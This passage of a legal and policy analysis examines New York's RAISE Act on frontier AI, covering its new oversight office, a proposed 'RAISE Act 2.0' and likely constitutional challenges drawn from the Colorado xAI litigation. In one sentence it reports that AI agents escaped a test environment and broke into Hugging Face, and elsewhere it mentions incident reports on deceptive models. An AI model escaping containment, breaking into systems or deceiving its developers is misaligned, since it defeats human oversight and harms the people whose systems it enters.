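Hochul was speaking at a news conference with James, Gounardes and Bores, where she announced DIGIT's first full-time employee. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director and took charge of putting the act into effect. The office must also publish yearly reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. One full-time employee about three months before the act's start date is a small staff for an office that will receive incident reports from the world's largest AI companies.

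DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University the same day to test advanced AI systems independently. More than 80 researchers from around the state will take part, using the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. The center could give DIGIT expertise that it lacks. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to let outsiders test unreleased models, so the researchers will need the companies' cooperation to test them.

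James announced her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit a week later. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. Besides its work on the RAISE Act, the unit helps enforce state laws on chatbots and suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. In September James's office had publicized an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. The portal gives employees somewhere to take information, which partly makes up for the act's lack of whistleblower rules, but it adds no protection against being fired.

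New York has also moved beyond disclosure. In July, Hochul issued an executive order halting construction of large data centers for a year. The halt is a much blunter restriction on the industry than anything in the RAISE Act, but it falls in an area that Trump's order would largely leave to the states. In September, she said New York could look into requiring a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system in an emergency.

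Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright went further at the end of October with a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would:

- require examiners licensed by the state to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments;
- make developers report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated;
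- let DIGIT limit the computing power used for training or automated research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk;
- let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activity, including a model's deployment in New York.

The last of these would restore a power that Hochul's amendments removed. The bill would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including well-funded laboratories whose revenue is too low for the current act's heavier duties to apply. In July, AI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the state needed its own examiners because outside investigators of the break-in got only a few days and limited access to company information.

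New York's two-year legislative session ends this month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. The bill would make New York's approach somewhat less aligned with California's. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered faster work on independent safety audits, so the two states may keep similar policies on outside examination, but California's law has nothing like a state limit on computing power.

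## Could a court strike down the RAISE Act without a new act of Congress?

A court probably could not strike down the whole act. Until Congress passes a preemption statute, opponents have to rely on the Constitution and existing federal laws, and most of their arguments apply poorly to the RAISE Act. The most serious is a First Amendment challenge to the requirement that large developers publish risk assessments.

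### Can the president or an agency preempt it?

A president's instructions to his own officials do not override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not displace Texas's limits on repeat challenges to a conviction, even though Bush was trying to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

The administration's best precedent comes from foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. The Justice Department could similarly argue that AI policy is part of America's competition with China. But the RAISE Act doesn't interfere with any such agreement,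 and a wish to stay ahead of China is much less specific than a settlement with Germany.

The December 2025 order also undercuts the argument. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) points out, the order tells officials to act consistently with existing law and separately asks Congress for a preemption statute. That request would be unnecessary if the order could preempt state laws by itself. A challenge based on the order alone would almost certainly fail.

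An agency regulation would have a better chance, but the FTC has only proposed a policy statement, which is weaker. The statement covers how AI companies steer their models' answers. The FTC announced it on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline.

The FTC's theory is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. AI companies lead customers to expect accurate and useful answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them. Under this theory, a state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it. The FTC gave Colorado's AI law as an example. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission would consider customers deceived even if the company's goal was to comply with state law.

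*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) objects that complying with a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that only Congress can preempt such laws. The second point is slightly too broad, because authorized regulations can also preempt them, but a policy statement is not a regulation and instead tells the public how an agency reads the law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an order against Comcast that the FCC had based on its own internet policy statement. Judges would likewise decide for themselves what Section 5 means, and the FTC concedes that the statute has no express preemption clause.

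The theory fits the RAISE Act poorly in any case, because the act makes developers follow published safeguards that they choose themselves. An opponent could argue that New York is still altering the models' answers, since some safeguards train models to refuse requests. But publishing the safeguards makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding anything, and the FTC itself proposes prominent disclosure as a cure for deception.

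At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not stop Attorney General Letitia James from enforcing the RAISE Act.

### What happened in Colorado?

The first state AI law that the Trump administration challenged in court was Colorado's SB 24-205. It required developers and users of AI tools to take steps against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes to the law since he signed it in 2024, and legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

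Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April to challenge Colorado's AI Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, and a claim that key provisions were too vague. xAI argued that it would have to retrain Grok to match Colorado's view of fairness. The company, which had no offices in Colorado, also argued that the law applied to any system affecting even one resident of the state.

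On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making developers "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", according to *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (Mekelburg, 2026). The department objected in particular to an exception for algorithms that promote diversity or redress past discrimination.

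Both sides then agreed to wait for the legislature. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Legislators replaced the law in May, before the court ruled on an injunction. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. It requires documentation from developers and notices to consumers, and it divides liability between developers and users under existing discrimination law.

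The administration got a narrower law without winning in court. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but in March, before xAI sued, Polis had published his own plan to rewrite the law.

Only some of the Colorado claims could carry over to New York.

| Claim against Colorado's law | Could it work against the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|
| It forces developers to change what their models say | No. The act does not regulate models' answers |
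| It compels developers to disclose information | Yes. This is the strongest claim |
| It regulates business outside the state | Possibly, but recent precedent is unfavorable |
| Its terms are too vague | Weakly. The act gives numbers for deaths and damage, but "materially contribute" leaves room for dispute |
| It requires or encourages discrimination | No. The act does not sort people by race, sex or religion |

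Losing the equal protection claim would hurt the Justice Department more than a company. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the US attorney general join important private suits about equal protection, but not suits about speech or commerce. Without that claim, the department would need another basis to intervene or sue in New York, or it could just file a brief supporting a company.

### Does the act reach too far beyond New York?

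The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Courts strike down nearly every law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. The RAISE Act doesn't favor local businesses, because its thresholds are the same for a company in Manhattan and one in San Francisco.

A challenger could argue that most of the companies the RAISE Act burdens are in other states. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners running gas stations in Maryland, even though every refiner was from out of state. The ban gave local companies no advantage over outside competitors in the same position.

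The better argument is that the act reaches beyond New York. A developer in California writes one safety framework for a model it offers everywhere, so New York's rules affect work done almost entirely in California. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, similarly complained that Colorado's law covered developers with no presence in the state.

The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change how they raised pigs or give up the California market. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state.

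The court left open some challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. New York's act avoids most of that problem because it covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly there. The hardest case is the duty to report on risks from internal use. If a company used an unreleased model only in its California offices, the act's own limit would seem to exclude that model, and the company would have a good objection if DIGIT demanded reports on it anyway. New York could avoid the constitutional problem by accepting that the act excludes such models, but it would then learn less about the most advanced ones.

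A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court decides whether the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why. Some thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against the moral interests of California voters, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six justices still accepted that courts could sometimes apply the test, so a challenger could use *Pike* against New York.

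The challenger would say that New York's benefits are speculative and that California already requires most of the same disclosures. But the burden is smaller than it was in *Ross*. Pork producers had to rebuild barns or reduce their herds, while AI developers mostly have to write documents and file reports, many of which California already requires. A judge who found it impossible to compare pig welfare with farmers' costs would find it no easier to compare the lower risk of catastrophe that New York claims with developers' costs.

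The challenge therefore looks weak. It would be stronger if states imposed rules that no company could follow at the same time, but New York, California and Illinois have not done so.

### Does the act compel speech?

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that make them speak as well as from laws that silence them. The outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

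- *Strict scrutiny* requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive it.
- *Central Hudson* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* is the easiest for the state. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

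The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply the test to a California law requiring pregnancy centers to provide notices about state-funded abortions, because abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since tried to show that other required disclosures are controversial too.

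#### Published frameworks and risk assessments

New York can easily defend requiring a model's release date, languages and intended uses, because these are facts about a product that customers may want. The framework and the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are harder to defend because they require judgment. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated must still write about it in the state's terms.

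Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, help the challenger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar material. It applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on fraught political topics. In the other case, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, because this made businesses "opine on" that risk. The RAISE Act also makes companies give opinions about risk.

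New York would reply that the California laws concerned other people's speech. A company can describe how it protects its model weights without saying which political posts are hateful. New York also sets no safety threshold and supplies no wording, so a company can write that it considers a danger remote. The judges in *X Corp.* suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. This helps New York more against companies that already have frameworks than against one that must write a framework because of the law.

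The closest AI case so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might eventually win. Sokhansanj and Arnold think the appeal could affect other AI transparency laws. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute announced a brief defending the California law, even though the institute usually argues for stronger speech rights.

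A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably go to a federal court in New York, where Ninth Circuit decisions are not binding. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, has been more willing to uphold disclosure laws. It applied *Zauderer* to Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury in 2001 and to New York City's requirement for calorie counts on menus in 2009, although neither was limited to correcting misleading advertisements.

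On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed X's challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act. Stempel (2026) reported that the law makes social media companies disclose how they monitor hate speech, extremism and disinformation, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring. The RAISE Act should be easier to defend than that law because it concerns the safety of a company's own product. But one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and the Supreme Court could narrow *Zauderer*.

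New York therefore has the better case on published frameworks, but its case on risk assessments is less certain. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths but might struggle to prove that publishing risk summaries is the narrowest way to do so. Striking down the entire publication requirement would be harder, because the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a court must consider a law's full range of applications before striking it down as a whole under the First Amendment. A judge could block the risk summaries and leave the rest of the act in force.

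#### Confidential incident reports

The incident reports go to DIGIT, not to the public. New York's public records law does not cover them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Governments routinely require private reports about workplace deaths, plane crashes and drug side effects, and courts seldom treat them as serious threats to free speech. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's speech challenge to a filing requirement, partly because the filings went only to the regulator.

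Confidentiality alone would not necessarily protect New York's reporting requirement, because the child-risk assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked were also confidential. But businesses had to predict harm from content in those assessments, while most of New York's incident reports describe something that has already injured or killed someone. A company that lost control of a model in a fatal accident would have trouble arguing that its report of the accident expresses a political opinion.

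Reports about a deceptive model require more judgment, since the developer must decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, but a free-speech challenge to the 72-hour rule still looks weak. Among the confidential filings, the summaries of internal-use risks are the most vulnerable to such a challenge because they are predictions.

#### The warning-label lawsuit

New York is already defending another technology law that takes effect on 1 January. NetChoice sued on 13 November to block the law's mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) called the warnings "state-scripted" messages.

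The warning appears for ten seconds when a user aged 17 or younger first opens an app each day, and for 30 seconds after three hours of use, according to Pauze's *New York Wants To Force Social Media Apps To Display Mental Health* (2026). Users can't skip it. The text cites the Surgeon General on the possible harms of excessive use, but NetChoice argues that research on those harms is inconclusive and that the label misstates the Surgeon General's findings. A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado requirement in November 2025, finding that it would probably fail strict scrutiny. Colorado has appealed, and NetChoice (2026) cites the decision in its challenge to Minnesota's labels.

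The RAISE Act is much less intrusive. Developers choose their own words and publish them on their own websites, and nobody has to read a framework before using a chatbot. If New York loses the label case because the state wrote the message or because the message interrupts other people's speech, that reasoning would not threaten the RAISE Act. A ruling that scientific disagreement makes a disclosure too "controversial" for *Zauderer* would be more dangerous to the Act, since experts also disagree about catastrophic risk.

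### Who could sue?

No lawsuit against the RAISE Act has been reported. California's SB 53 has been in force since January, but the AI transparency case Sokhansanj and Arnold described in their June survey of the field was about AB 2013, not SB 53.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the court could remedy. A large frontier developer could easily show such an injury, because complying costs money and James can seek penalties if it doesn't comply. The developer would not have to break the law first, because courts accept a credible threat of enforcement. A smaller frontier developer would have more trouble, since the act sets no fine for it. A trade group such as NetChoice could sue on behalf of a member that has standing.

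Even developers with standing may have little reason to sue. The largest already have to publish frameworks in California, so a victory in New York alone would save them little work. Suing would also mean arguing in public that they should not have to explain how they prevent disasters. The most likely target is the risk summaries, though a company might also sue if DIGIT used its rulemaking power to demand much more.

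xAI is the most obvious candidate. It has already challenged AI laws in California and Colorado, and Musk's social media company, X, has sued New York over disclosure. Investors are interested in these arguments too. Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of the super PAC that opposed Bores, has published a legal primer on state AI laws. One part, a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, considers whether requirements to publish risk reports could violate the Constitution. The firm would probably lack standing itself, but a developer it had invested in could bring the case.
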